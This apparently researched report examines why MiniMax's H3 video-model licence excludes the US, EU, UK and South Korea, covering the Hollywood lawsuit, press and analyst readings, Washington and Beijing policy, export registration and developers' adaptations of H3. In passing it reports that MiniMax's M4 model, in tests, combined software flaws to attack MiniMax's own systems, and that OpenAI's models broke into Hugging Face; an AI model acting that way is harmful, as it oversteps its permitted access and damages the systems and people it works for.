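MiniMax's best answer rests on the relief the studios requested. They want the court to stop the infringement and require copyright protection measures, but they have not asked it to close Hailuo altogether. MiniMax could lose the case and still run a filtered service in the United States, but it could not recall published weights. The suit already covers the hosted service, whereas a free American release of the weights would have given the studios something new to sue over.

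The legal advantage of hosting the model depends on how well MiniMax's filters work. In 2025 the studios alleged that MiniMax made no reasonable effort to block their characters on Hailuo. If that were still true, hosting would give the company little legal advantage. MiniMax may also have kept the API available to American users for the revenue, so its availability does not show that the company trusted its safeguards.

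### What the clause can do if Americans can still download H3

The exclusion did not keep H3 out of the United States, since nothing appears to have blocked downloads. The studios are not parties to the licence, so the clause does not limit their right to sue. How much the clause helps MiniMax depends on what the studios would have to prove.

The clause does nothing about the studios' allegation that MiniMax copied their works to build its models, since that copying would have happened before anyone read a licence. In October 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss a similar claim against another Chinese developer, ByteDance, by YouTube creators who say it took millions of their videos to train its video models, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. The clause also doesn't help MiniMax much on jurisdiction in the present case, where Blumenfeld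 relied on the trademark application.

The exclusions could help MiniMax defend against the claim that it encouraged other people to infringe. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement. AI companies have tried to use the decision, and Nanonoble cited it when asking Blumenfeld to dismiss the case. In a separate suit against the image generator Midjourney, the studios argue that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

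If the studios are right, MiniMax's intentions matter a lot. A licence that forbids American use, and offers permission only to applicants who commit to safeguards, is some evidence that the company did not invite Americans to make clips of Darth Vader. An Instagram advertisement featuring the Joker suggests the opposite. A court would also look at how MiniMax behaved, and the studios could point to the open downloads and to Ryan Lee's remark that applicants get access automatically.

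Fewer clips made by American users might also help MiniMax defend its training. In cases about text models, judges have accepted that training can be fair use when the output does not resemble the originals. The studios' emphasis on lookalike characters may weaken that defence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. Yelena Ambartsumian, a copyright lawyer quoted in the article, says the image generators' "giant bet" includes the argument that training is lawful.

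Clips made by ordinary users could be particularly damaging to MiniMax. Chat GPT Is Eating the World notes that a British court has questioned how much can be learned from examples produced by a copyright owner's investigators, compared with real use. Thousands of public clips of Disney characters from American users of H3 would give the studios evidence of real use, which their investigators could not provide. The exclusion may discourage some of those users, especially companies with legal departments.

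MiniMax can therefore argue that the clause was easy to add and reduced its risk, but did not eliminate it. Established American businesses would be unlikely to build products on a model they had no licence to use, and those products would have brought H3 the most users and the most attention from the studios. Hobbyists who ignored the terms would at least do so against MiniMax's instructions.

But MiniMax could easily have taken a stronger measure. Hugging Face lets publishers gate a model, so that each person must request access before downloading it. MiniMax could have used a gate to ask people where they lived and direct Americans to its application form. Some people would have lied, but the gate would have been much better evidence that the company meant the exclusion. Instead, MiniMax relied on the text of the licence alone, which suggests that it cared more about being able to show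 a court that it had not authorised American use than about preventing that use.

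## How the press and China analysts read the decision

Around 6 August, three days after MiniMax published H3's weights, Alex Colville titled an issue of his newsletter "MiniMax Just Locked Out the West". Colville studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank in Canberra, and had launched the newsletter, *AI Under Heaven*, two weeks earlier. The newsletter's entry in the Reletter directory also carries his one-line summary of the item, "MiniMax to the West: 'no open-weights for you.'"

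The title and summary present the exclusion as something MiniMax did to a political bloc. They give no motive, so Colville could have blamed the lawsuit, revenue or Beijing. "Locked out" also overstates the exclusion, because people in the excluded countries could pay for the hosted API or apply for a separate licence, and nothing appears to have stopped them from downloading the files.

The timing made a political interpretation tempting. According to Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited*, three senior White House officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot on 22 July of training its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. One of them called it a "heist". Less than two weeks later, another Chinese company, MiniMax, published the leading video model H3 under a licence that excluded US users. The other item in Colville's August summary also concerned distillation, the practice of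 training one model on another's outputs, and described how the Communist Party's main theoretical journal had defended it.

### Colville's July argument about "open source"

Two weeks before the H3 licence appeared, Colville argued in ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* that China's commitment to open AI was looser than it sounded. The *Wall Street Journal* and other newspapers had taken Xi Jinping's speech on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai as an endorsement of open-source models. Colville pointed out that Xi had used a four-character slogan, 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), which dates from China's first official AI policy document, in 2017.

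Colville's main evidence is the slogan's history. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, his longer version for ASPI's blog, The Strategist, says state media applied the slogan to cloud computing and data sets before ChatGPT. In March 2026 the state news agency Xinhua applied it to chip designs. If the phrase covers any sharing of AI resources, China could withhold its most capable models and still keep Xi's promise by sharing chip designs, software and weaker models. Colville expected a mixture of open and closed models.

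Colville's July argument does not fit H3 very well. He was writing about frontier models, particularly a future Chinese equivalent of Mythos, the Anthropic model that can find security flaws in software by itself. A government has obvious reasons to control a model like that, but H3 only makes short video clips. Colville also had in mind a decision by China's leaders, and cited a Reuters report that they had discussed restricting foreign access to some AI products. MiniMax presented the H3 licence as its own decision.

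### What news outlets reported

The first stories about H3 described it as a gain for openness. Before anyone had seen the licence, Eduardo Baptista wrote for Reuters that publishing the weights would extend Chinese developers' open-weight approach to video, where many prominent models are proprietary. The Decoder celebrated H3 as the first open model to top a video ranking and named the licence's $20 million revenue limit as the catch.

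The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the territorial limits by 5 August. According to 박's account, the paper linked them to the growing number of copyright suits over training data and AI-generated output, and said Chinese companies were tightening their licences in major markets while continuing to pursue an open-source strategy. On this view, H3 was not a move away from open source, since a company can give its model away in most of the world while restricting it where it is most likely to be sued. H3 is the only example in 박's account, although Tencent's licences would have been another.

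박's article for the South Korean site iNews24 listed Korea first among the restricted places in its headline, but treated the exclusion calmly. 박 attributed the limits to regulation and copyright, and quoted no Korean developer or official. The article said that Korea, like the US and the EU, was developing or enforcing AI laws, but did not name a Korean rule that H3 might breach. It described the Hollywood suit in some detail, so Korean readers learned more about why MiniMax had excluded Americans than about why it had excluded Koreans.

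Two Chinese outlets were more combative. Kuai Keji wrote in its headline that MiniMax had no choice and that Americans had themselves to blame. It noted that H3 was unusual because Chinese open models are usually available worldwide and any restrictions tend to concern commercial use. But it said the reason was less conspiratorial than many people imagined. It said Americans had lost the model because of a lawsuit by American companies, and that any American who still wanted it could promise to take responsibility. CBINEWS also rejected speculation about a geopolitical motive. It called the restriction a defensive measure against an existing legal risk and said MiniMax wanted to avoid weakening its position in the American court.

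These two articles contain less independent judgement than they seem to. Both rely on Ryan Lee's reply on X, present the facts in nearly the same order and end on the same point, so CBINEWS may have rewritten the earlier story. Neither explains why the licence also excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. CBINEWS says in its headline that copyright forced MiniMax to cancel the open release in 欧美, "Europe and America", but the only lawsuit it describes is American. Neither outlet names anyone who held the geopolitical view it rejects.

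The most critical editorial appeared in *The AI Engineering Skills Map* (2026), the 14 August issue of The Batch, the newsletter of the American education company DeepLearning.AI. The editors praised H3 as a strong and much cheaper rival to Google's video model, but wrote that "it makes no sense to restrict use of weights by country", except to prevent uses that would break local law. They said such limits violate the basic meaning of openness and hoped other developers would not copy them. They called the moment a "paranoid period of AI development" but did not accuse MiniMax of acting for political reasons.

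The territorial exclusion makes more sense as protection for MiniMax than as a way of preventing illegal use, although MiniMax could reply that it was worried about those local laws. The H3 licence already prohibits uses that violate local law, as The Batch also reports. A user in Paris who made an illegal deepfake would breach that clause whether or not the licence covered France. The exclusion also forbids her lawful clips, such as an animation of her own drawings.

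### Legal caution

MiniMax, the *South China Morning Post* and the two Chinese outlets all attributed the exclusion to legal caution. This explanation depends on three assumptions: that publishing weights carries more legal risk in the four excluded places than elsewhere, that MiniMax can manage the risk of a hosted service better than the risk of a download, and that MiniMax would prefer to have users everywhere. MiniMax stated that preference when it described the limit as "not yet".

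Four parties in Shanghai, Hong Kong and mainland China's trade press gave the same explanation, but their agreement adds little corroboration because the news outlets mostly repeated what MiniMax had told them. The outlets also added background on the lawsuit, which does support the explanation because the court record is public and the timing fits. They offered no comparable evidence about Europe, Britain or South Korea, where the explanation still depends on MiniMax's own account.

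If legal caution explains the exclusions, they should follow the legal risk. MiniMax should lift the American exclusion soon after a settlement or a favourable judgment, and should not restrict models that cannot draw film characters. The unrestricted music licence and the four exclusions that EconoTimes reported for H3-Image both fit this explanation. The prediction about the American exclusion remains untested while the case is pending.

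MiniMax and Kuai Keji also explained the caution slightly differently. MiniMax wrote about protecting minors, preventing infringement and using AI responsibly. Kuai Keji said more bluntly that Americans could have the model if they accepted the liability. Kuai Keji's explanation fits better with a licence that makes users cover MiniMax's losses and with applications that, according to Lee, are approved automatically.

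### A commercial push towards the API and paid licences

MiniMax also had financial reasons to want foreign users to pay. Writers who made this argument were mostly discussing other models, but it readily applies to H3. The most detailed version is 钛媒体's *免费的代价* ("The price of free"), which a Chinese business site published on 10 September. It argues that once a developer releases its weights, the revenue goes to whoever owns the servers that run them. By the middle of 2026 Chinese models handled more than 60% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, but their makers did not earn a matching share of the revenue. In China, a price war had cut their prices for some services from several yuan to a few tenths of a yuan per million tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill).

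MiniMax depends on foreign customers more than most Chinese companies do. 钛媒体 reports that international markets supplied 73% of its revenue in 2025. The United States accounted for roughly 20%, according to *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades*, an article about the earlier text model M2.7 in CIW's newsletter on Chinese business. MiniMax had been listed in Hong Kong only since January, and its valuation was under pressure in early August. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug 6)* (2026) attributed the pressure to the price war and to a large share unlock, the date when early investors become free to sell.

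The API prices listed in The Batch show how much revenue MiniMax might have lost by offering Americans a free licence. The company charges $0.08 per second for video at 768p and $0.13 at 2K, plus small fees for some reference material. A Los Angeles studio that makes a thousand 15-second clips a month would pay about $1,200 at 768p and $1,950 at 2K. If the studio could legally run H3-Base on its own graphics cards, it would pay MiniMax nothing for the 768p clips.

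MiniMax had already restricted commercial use of its text models. It released M2 in October 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but required permission for commercial use of M2.7. According to 钛媒体, M3's licence sets a threshold of $20 million in annual revenue from the product that uses the model. Businesses below the threshold must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify the company. Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence uses the same figure but applies it to companies that sell access to the model. Moonshot was also seeking up to 30% of the revenue from large American cloud providers.

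These licences show that Chinese developers wanted large users to pay. But they require payment without excluding any country, which weakens the commercial explanation for H3's exclusions. H3's own revenue threshold also applies wherever a company is based, so the users restricted only by the territorial limit are mainly hobbyists, researchers and small firms, who have the least money to spend.

According to 钛媒体, Zhipu, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence because it earns 86.5% of its revenue from its own platform and API. It expects people who try the model elsewhere to become paying customers. MiniMax had a similar opportunity with H3, because anyone running H3-Base at home has a reason to pay for the two components that MiniMax kept on its servers. By forbidding Americans and Europeans to run H3-Base, MiniMax also risked losing some of those sales.

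If revenue was the main motive, MiniMax would probably keep the exclusions after the Hollywood suit ends and charge for separate licences. It would probably also extend the limits to other models that compete with a paid API, including ones that pose little copyright risk. The unrestricted music licence is evidence against that motive, and Lee did not mention a fee when he told an applicant that access was automatic. Comfy's paid licences, on sale from late August, are better evidence of a commercial plan, but Comfy offers them worldwide.

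A weaker version of the commercial explanation is more convincing. MiniMax may have excluded the four places for legal reasons, and done so more readily because customers there could still buy the API. A company with no paid service to offer Americans would have had to accept the legal risk or lose them altogether.

### A retreat from Chinese openness

Colville's title seems to be the closest any China analyst writing about H3 by name has come to describing a wider retreat from openness. CIW had already written of a fading "open-source era" in its headline about M2.7. In one version of this idea, Beijing wants to keep valuable AI away from rivals and companies act accordingly. In the other, companies close their models because openness has become too expensive, whatever Beijing wants.

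China specialists were debating both versions in July, before the H3 licence existed, and Xi's speech was the main evidence:

- Sheehan, in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, found no retreat. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, had looked for a hint that Beijing would qualify its support for open weights, and concluded that Xi had restated the existing position.
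- Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China found Xi's renewed commitment notable, because people were speculating that Chinese companies could not keep releasing open models for much longer. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of responses to the speech, she gave cost as one of the reasons for that speculation, since larger models are more expensive to train and so push companies towards products they can charge for.
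- He, in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, argued that China's commitment was real but depended on conditions that might not last. Alex He writes for CIGI, a Canadian think tank.
- Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reported that the heads of Chinese AI companies felt no government pressure to close their models. It nevertheless suspected that openness was less secure than they believed, because Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions.

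Sheehan and Colville can both be right, because Sheehan was asking whether Xi had announced a change and Colville was asking whether Xi's words would prevent one. Neither answer explains why MiniMax excluded users in the US, EU, UK and South Korea from the licence for its H3 video model.

Colville's visit to Moonshot in April gives a reason not to attribute every company decision to the state. He met three of its engineers. One told him that without open releases "no-one knows who we are", and the group acknowledged that the marketing team preferred closed models because of the revenue. He did not get the impression that the company had thought very hard about the geopolitical consequences of its work. He cautioned that Moonshot was trying to charm a group of Western writers and that nobody should conclude much from an hour's conversation. Still, the disagreement he heard about was between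 engineers and marketers, with no mention of officials.

Kimi K3 is a better test of whether Chinese companies are withholding models from Americans as a political response. Its developer, Moonshot, had the clearest provocation, since White House officials had accused it by name. But 钛媒体 reports that Moonshot published K3's weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download, modify and use commercially, subject to its terms for large businesses. K3 is also strategically far more important than H3, because it can write software and came close to the best American models.

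Companies outside China were also restricting access to their video and image models at the time. The Batch reports that Black Forest Labs, a German developer known for publishing weights, offered its new FLUX 3 only through an API. Developers in Germany could download weights for MiniMax's model, though its licence did not allow them to use it, but they could not download FLUX 3. This suggests that cost and competition can make a company less open without Beijing's involvement.

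If H3's exclusions had been part of a state-led retreat, MiniMax should have had trouble releasing later models abroad, and restrictions should have fallen mainly on the most powerful models. Beijing proposed export controls on AI in October. But within days an account linked to state television said that MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

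MiniMax's M4, a text and coding model, fits Colville's July argument much better than H3 does. On 8 December the state-run *Global Times* reported that MiniMax had removed some capabilities from M4's public version and would offer them separately to a limited set of approved research institutions in China (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). In tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes and combined software flaws to attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax was withholding dangerous abilities from the public everywhere and reserving them for Chinese institutions, whereas it published the same H3 files to everyone and varied only the legal permission.

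### What "the West" leaves out

The licence's list of "Excluded Territories", which Shinku copied into a Hugging Face discussion, is a poor match for the word in Colville's title. The list includes South Korea but not Japan, though people who count South Korea as politically part of the West often count Japan too. It also omits Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland, so Colville's colleagues in Canberra could run H3 under the standard licence without asking MiniMax for permission.

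"The United States and its allies" would be a better label, but it is also inaccurate, because the licence does not exclude Canada, Australia or Japan, which are among Washington's closest allies. Japan's absence from the list is the most telling, because Beijing and Tokyo had quarrelled openly over Taiwan in late 2025. Xi made a state visit to South Korea that same autumn. Someone choosing countries to punish on China's behalf would be unlikely to have excluded South Korea and spared Japan.

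Only a vaguer version of the geopolitical explanation is still plausible. MiniMax might have felt freer to exclude Americans because US-China relations were bad, or expected Chinese readers to approve, as Kuai Keji's headline suggests some did. But politics would then explain only why the exclusion was easy, not why MiniMax chose those places. Tencent's earlier list makes a political explanation even harder to support, since it included the EU, the UK and South Korea but not the United States.

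The other explanations don't fully fit the exclusion list either. Japan's copyright law permits most AI training on published works, so a cautious lawyer might well leave Japan off the list. But Australia is also missing from it, and is no safer than Britain on that point, because its government ruled out a similar exception in October 2025. A company trying to sell more API access would have good reason to exclude Japan, Canada and Australia, where businesses can afford to pay. The omissions are easier to understand if MiniMax copied most of the list from an existing licence.

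## What governments said and did

No official or legislator in Washington, Brussels, London, Seoul or Beijing appears to have commented publicly on H3 or its licence by early December 2026. This is not very surprising, since a company is normally free to choose who it gives its work to, and people in the excluded countries could still buy access to the hosted API, so no government had an obvious grievance. Officials in Washington and Beijing said a lot about Chinese AI that summer, but about other models.

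South Korea came closest to a public argument. On 1 December 2026, Kuai Keji (快科技) reported in *韩国网友不满：中国开源AI大模型不能授权给韩国人用* that Korean internet users were unhappy with Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent for leaving Korea out of the free licences for their latest models. Kuai Keji said the companies were complying with local law and blamed Korean policy, which it accused of copying the EU's excessive regulation. It named no Korean law and quoted no official. In August it had similarly blamed the American exclusion on an American lawsuit.

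### The dispute in Washington

MiniMax published H3's weights during an American argument about Chinese language models. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights. On 21 July, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft". The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale, covert distillation of American models.

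Bessent also wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

Parts of the administration had wanted to act against Chinese open models for at least a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources, describes several attempts in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding some Chinese AI developers to the Entity List and circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation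 stopped all of these plans, but some of those officials had left by July 2026, and support for a ban was growing again.

Open weights also had well-connected defenders. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed AI companies wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. Nvidia hosted a letter defending open weights that had 77 signatories at one count, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. OpenAI and Google signed after the first version appeared, but Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

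Uren gives a practical reason for keeping Chinese models available. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safety restrictions hindered the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which it could do because it had the weights and permission to run them. It also hosts H3's weights, but as an American company it would need a separate licence to run them.

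Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a former State Department adviser on China, published a proposal on 3 August, the day MiniMax released H3's weights. He wanted the US government to sanction companies that use networks of fake accounts to copy American models, but to leave ordinary distillation and open weights alone. He also proposed that AI services in the United States disclose which base model they use. He argued that sanctions could deter future copying but could not remove models already in circulation, because "open model weights cannot be unreleased". MiniMax had given much the same reason for treating H3's weights differently from its API.

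### Where MiniMax itself was named

American officials had named MiniMax in a warning about distillation before H3 existed. The State Department cabled its diplomats worldwide, telling them to warn foreign governments about Chinese companies taking intellectual property from American AI developers. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to a Reuters report relayed in Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (May 2026). The Fudan article is hostile to the American campaign and calls the charge of theft a double standard, but that casts little doubt on its account of which companies the cable named.

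The cable followed Anthropic's accusation in February that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Claude produces text, so the accusation concerned MiniMax's language models, not its video models.

Fear of sanctions is a conceivable but unlikely reason for MiniMax to have excluded Americans from H3. A company that wanted less exposure to the United States because of sanctions would have restricted its text model M3 first, and M3 has no reported territorial limit. It would also have had little reason to exclude South Korea.

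### Permission withheld from the other side

The American debate was about whether the US government should stop Americans from using Chinese models. With H3, a Chinese company withheld permission instead. The immediate result is similar for a US studio that follows the rules, because in either case it cannot lawfully run the weights without someone's approval. But a government ban could also cover the API and carry public penalties, whereas MiniMax's restriction is a term in a private licence that MiniMax can waive for anyone who applies.

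The US government also had no ready means of doing what MiniMax did. American law had no way to control published weights, as Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. A January 2025 rule would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect.

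American opponents of Chinese models could have cited H3 as proof that a Chinese supplier may withdraw permission whenever it likes, and their critics could have cited it as a preview of what American developers would lose under a ban. No official seems to have made either argument publicly.

### The case for Beijing's involvement

Two news reports from July are the best reason to suspect that Chinese officials were behind the exclusion. Reuters reported on 7 July that the authorities had spent a month discussing with large technology companies whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) says the Ministry of Commerce was leading the talks. PYMNTS's *China Weighs Blocking Foreign Access to Top AI Models* says the limits under discussion covered both open and closed models.

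TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* summarises a later, more specific *Financial Times* report that officials were considering whether to stop foreign users from downloading the weights of the most advanced Chinese models while still letting them use those models online. A few weeks later, MiniMax offered Americans and Europeans a similar arrangement, with no general permission to use the weights but paid access to the same system through the API.

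The resemblance is limited. The officials were discussing a limit on all foreigners, but MiniMax gave Brazilians and Japanese the same standard licence as users in China. A government trying to keep the weights in the country would also have to block downloads, yet MiniMax put the files on an American website without an effective barrier. MiniMax also offered Americans individual permission in return for promises about American law, which would be a strange condition for Chinese officials to set.

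H3, a video model, was also an unlikely target, because Trivium China thought Beijing wanted a counterpart to Washington's influence over the release of dangerous tools such as Anthropic's Mythos. The reports named Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). That list may be incomplete, so MiniMax could also have attended.

### Xi's speech and the commerce ministry's reply

In late July, however, Beijing publicly supported open-source AI. In the Shanghai speech that Colville and others had analysed, Xi called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", as quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. He also called open-source AI a "historic opportunity", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. Colville fairly warns that such language leaves China free to withhold its best models, so the speech alone cannot rule out a secret instruction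 to MiniMax.

The Chinese commerce ministry's answer to the American accusations is better evidence, because it dealt with American access to Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dated 27 July, denied the distillation charge and called the sanctions threat "hegemonic". It also cited nearly 200 American startups that had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

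Seven days later MiniMax published a leading open model that those startups had no permission to use. If the ministry had ordered the exclusion, it would have undercut its own best argument against American sanctions. The same ministry was leading the talks on foreign access and defending American users of Chinese models, so a conflict between different parts of the government would not explain the contradiction.

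### Tiered controls

Cheung and Wang's analysis, published on 13 August by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes a policy of tiered governance that Chinese scholars and state media were then discussing. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented one version to a court round table in May. Under his version, developers of basic and general-purpose open technology would file paperwork with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Technology bearing directly on national security would in principle stay closed.

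Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed barring the release of weights that could help someone synthesise biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. H3 does neither, and it would probably belong in Chen's lowest tier. More importantly, Chen's tiers depend on what a model can do, and a model in the lowest tier would be available to Americans and Brazilians on the same terms. The proposals also had no legal force in August. They help explain what Beijing did in October, but not why the licence MiniMax had already published excluded particular countries.

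### The October export registration

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The official notice, 商务部 (2026), invited comments until 15 November but immediately required companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. Companies must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The requirement lasts until the final list takes effect, and licensing Chinese technology for use abroad counts as an export.

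The draft targeted much larger or more sensitive systems than H3. In *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more could face restrictions. H3's core network has 33 billion, less than 2% of that.

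Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, lists two other thresholds, which are training that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and capability in the global top ten. H3 might meet the capability threshold if officials counted rankings of video models, but Stan does not make clear how they would measure capability.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration. MiniMax confirmed this the next day in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The registration covers the open release and overseas licensing of "certain" models that MiniMax had recently released or expected to release, according to 第一财经's summary of the notice, *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The summary does not name H3 or any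 other model.

The October notice describes a duty to register and mentions no approval step for this interim period, although AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls the registration state approval. The two companies' models were already available abroad, so registering did not open foreign markets to them. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* explains that the proposed controls did not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. MiniMax could therefore have kept selling H3 clips to Americans without registering.

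No public information links the registration to H3. MiniMax had published H3-Base more than ten weeks before the requirement existed, and the notice does not cover technology that has entered the public domain through open release. "Recently released" might still include H3's undistilled weights, which Comfy was offering to enterprise customers but MiniMax had not published. If H3 met one of the thresholds, licensing those weights to a foreign customer could have required registration, because the notice also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. The registration is at least as likely to have been for a newer language model.

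Even if H3 was among the registered models, the registration would be evidence that MiniMax had met Beijing's requirements for licensing it abroad, but would not explain why MiniMax had refused the standard licence to people in the US, EU, UK and South Korea. The commerce ministry described the proposed controls as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Ministries tend to say that about export controls, but the notice lists no disfavoured countries.

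MiniMax might have acted on a guess about what Beijing wanted. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) cites the founder of a startup that sells AI to foreign businesses, who said that before October companies had to judge for themselves what Chinese rules allowed, and that many were cautious abroad as a result. The founder was describing small and medium-sized companies, but MiniMax faced the same unclear rules in August.

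That kind of caution doesn't easily explain why MiniMax kept the same four exclusions after the registration was complete. They appear in the H3-Image licence that EconoTimes described, which came out 18 days after the stock exchange notice. The comparison is imperfect because MiniMax may not have registered H3-Image, but by then the company had a working procedure for releasing models abroad under Chinese rules.

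## Use of H3 in the excluded countries from August to December 2026

No government acted on H3's licence, so its practical effect depended on MiniMax and developers in the excluded countries. Some developers in the United States and Europe began working with H3 within hours of its release. Over the next three months, they and others adapted it to run on smaller machines, made it much faster and wrote substitutes for the parts MiniMax had not released. Those in the excluded countries may have had permission, because MiniMax was offering separate licences, which Ryan Lee had described as automatic. A developer who obtained one had no particular reason to announce it.

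### Running H3 on ordinary computers

Comfy, which is based in San Francisco, supported H3 from the first day. Rob and Rolland (2026) announced in *MiniMax H3 Day-0 Support in ComfyUI* that the model would run on an RTX 3060, a mid-range graphics card from 2021. The card has far too little memory to hold the whole model, so ComfyUI keeps most of the weights in the computer's main memory and sends them to the card as needed. They also advertised 2K video, which only MiniMax's hosted system could produce at that time.

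The post was online within six hours of Yicai's notice of the release, so MiniMax had probably given Comfy the weights in advance. That would mean an American company had MiniMax's cooperation from the start.

H3 had to be adapted for Apple computers, because most software for video models is written for Nvidia cards. On 4 August, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who lives in California, published a test of H3 on a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip. He used a package by PipeNetwork that adapts the model to MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, and compresses its core network to 8 bits per weight. He downloaded about 115 gigabytes of files, and the model took just under 45 minutes to generate a clip.

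Willison found the video impressive but called the sound "weird speech-like garbage". His one-line prompt did not describe any sound, and H3-Base is meant to take a long structured description. If he had used MiniMax's servers, H3-Context-IR would have written that description for him.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the Redis database, wrote *h3.c*, a program that runs H3 directly on Apple's graphics hardware. It can generate clips from text, a first or last frame, or a set of reference images, video and audio. In his documentation, Sanfilippo reported generating a clip with sound in about 75 seconds on an M5 Max, with memory use peaking at 40.1 gigabytes. Willison's clip took 45 minutes, but the two clips may have differed in length and resolution, both of which strongly affect the time. One early user of *h3.c* measured a speed gain of only about 20% over ComfyUI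 on an older Mac, where a 15-second clip had taken an hour and a half.

Another Apple program, which vra describes in *mmh3turbo*, uses less memory, at 22 gigabytes for a very small picture and 31 at 768p. It also saves time by taking fewer steps. H3 starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, so halving the number of steps roughly halves the work. vra cut the usual 20 steps to 12 and saw no difference in the result. At four steps the output was much further from the original, so developers who wanted a very fast H3 had to retrain it.

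### Faster versions and substitutes for the missing parts

FastVideo, an open-source project started by the Hao AI Lab at the University of California San Diego, did this retraining. The resulting model, FastH3, needs only four steps. The team combined distillation with its own version of sparse attention, the computation-saving technique whose code MiniMax had not released.

According to the H3 recipe page of vLLM, a widely used program for running AI models on servers, FastH3 makes 15 seconds of 768p video with stereo sound in 10.8 seconds. A viewer could therefore watch the video as the system generates it. That speed requires eight Nvidia B300 data-centre processors, so it is relevant to companies that run video services and not to someone with a laptop.

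The American hosting company fal reached similar speeds with a version it calls H3 Max. Leiphone's *国产大模型企业半月「连签三单」，中国 AI 出海正在加速* (2026), an article about Chinese AI companies' foreign customers, says H3 Max makes a five-second clip at 768p in under three seconds. Developers used it for interactive broadcasts on the streaming site Twitch and for a round-the-clock "AI television station". Leiphone presents H3 Max as joint work between MiniMax and a partner, so fal probably had permission, though the article doesn't state the terms.

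Another project, *OpenH3-IR*, replaces H3-Context-IR. It turns an ordinary prompt into the structured document that H3-Base expects, with numbered labels for each reference picture and times for each cut. It runs on the user's machine, so the user does not have to send prompts or confidential pictures to MiniMax. OpenH3-IR would have helped with Willison's skunk, although it may write worse descriptions than MiniMax's component even when it gets the format right.

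### What the projects say about territory

The clearest warning about the excluded countries is in the model card for videorebirth's *hyperflow*, a derivative model that generates clips in eight steps. The card's opening lines state that anyone who downloads the files accepts the H3 licence, and that the licence does not cover the EU, the UK, South Korea or the US "without MiniMax's separate authorization".

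Willison's post does not mention territory or say whether he had applied for a licence. ComfyUI Wiki's *Comfy Is Now the Official Reseller of MiniMax H3 Commercial Licenses* (2026) and Comfy's own guide both say that the weights remain free for non-commercial use, and neither mentions the excluded countries.

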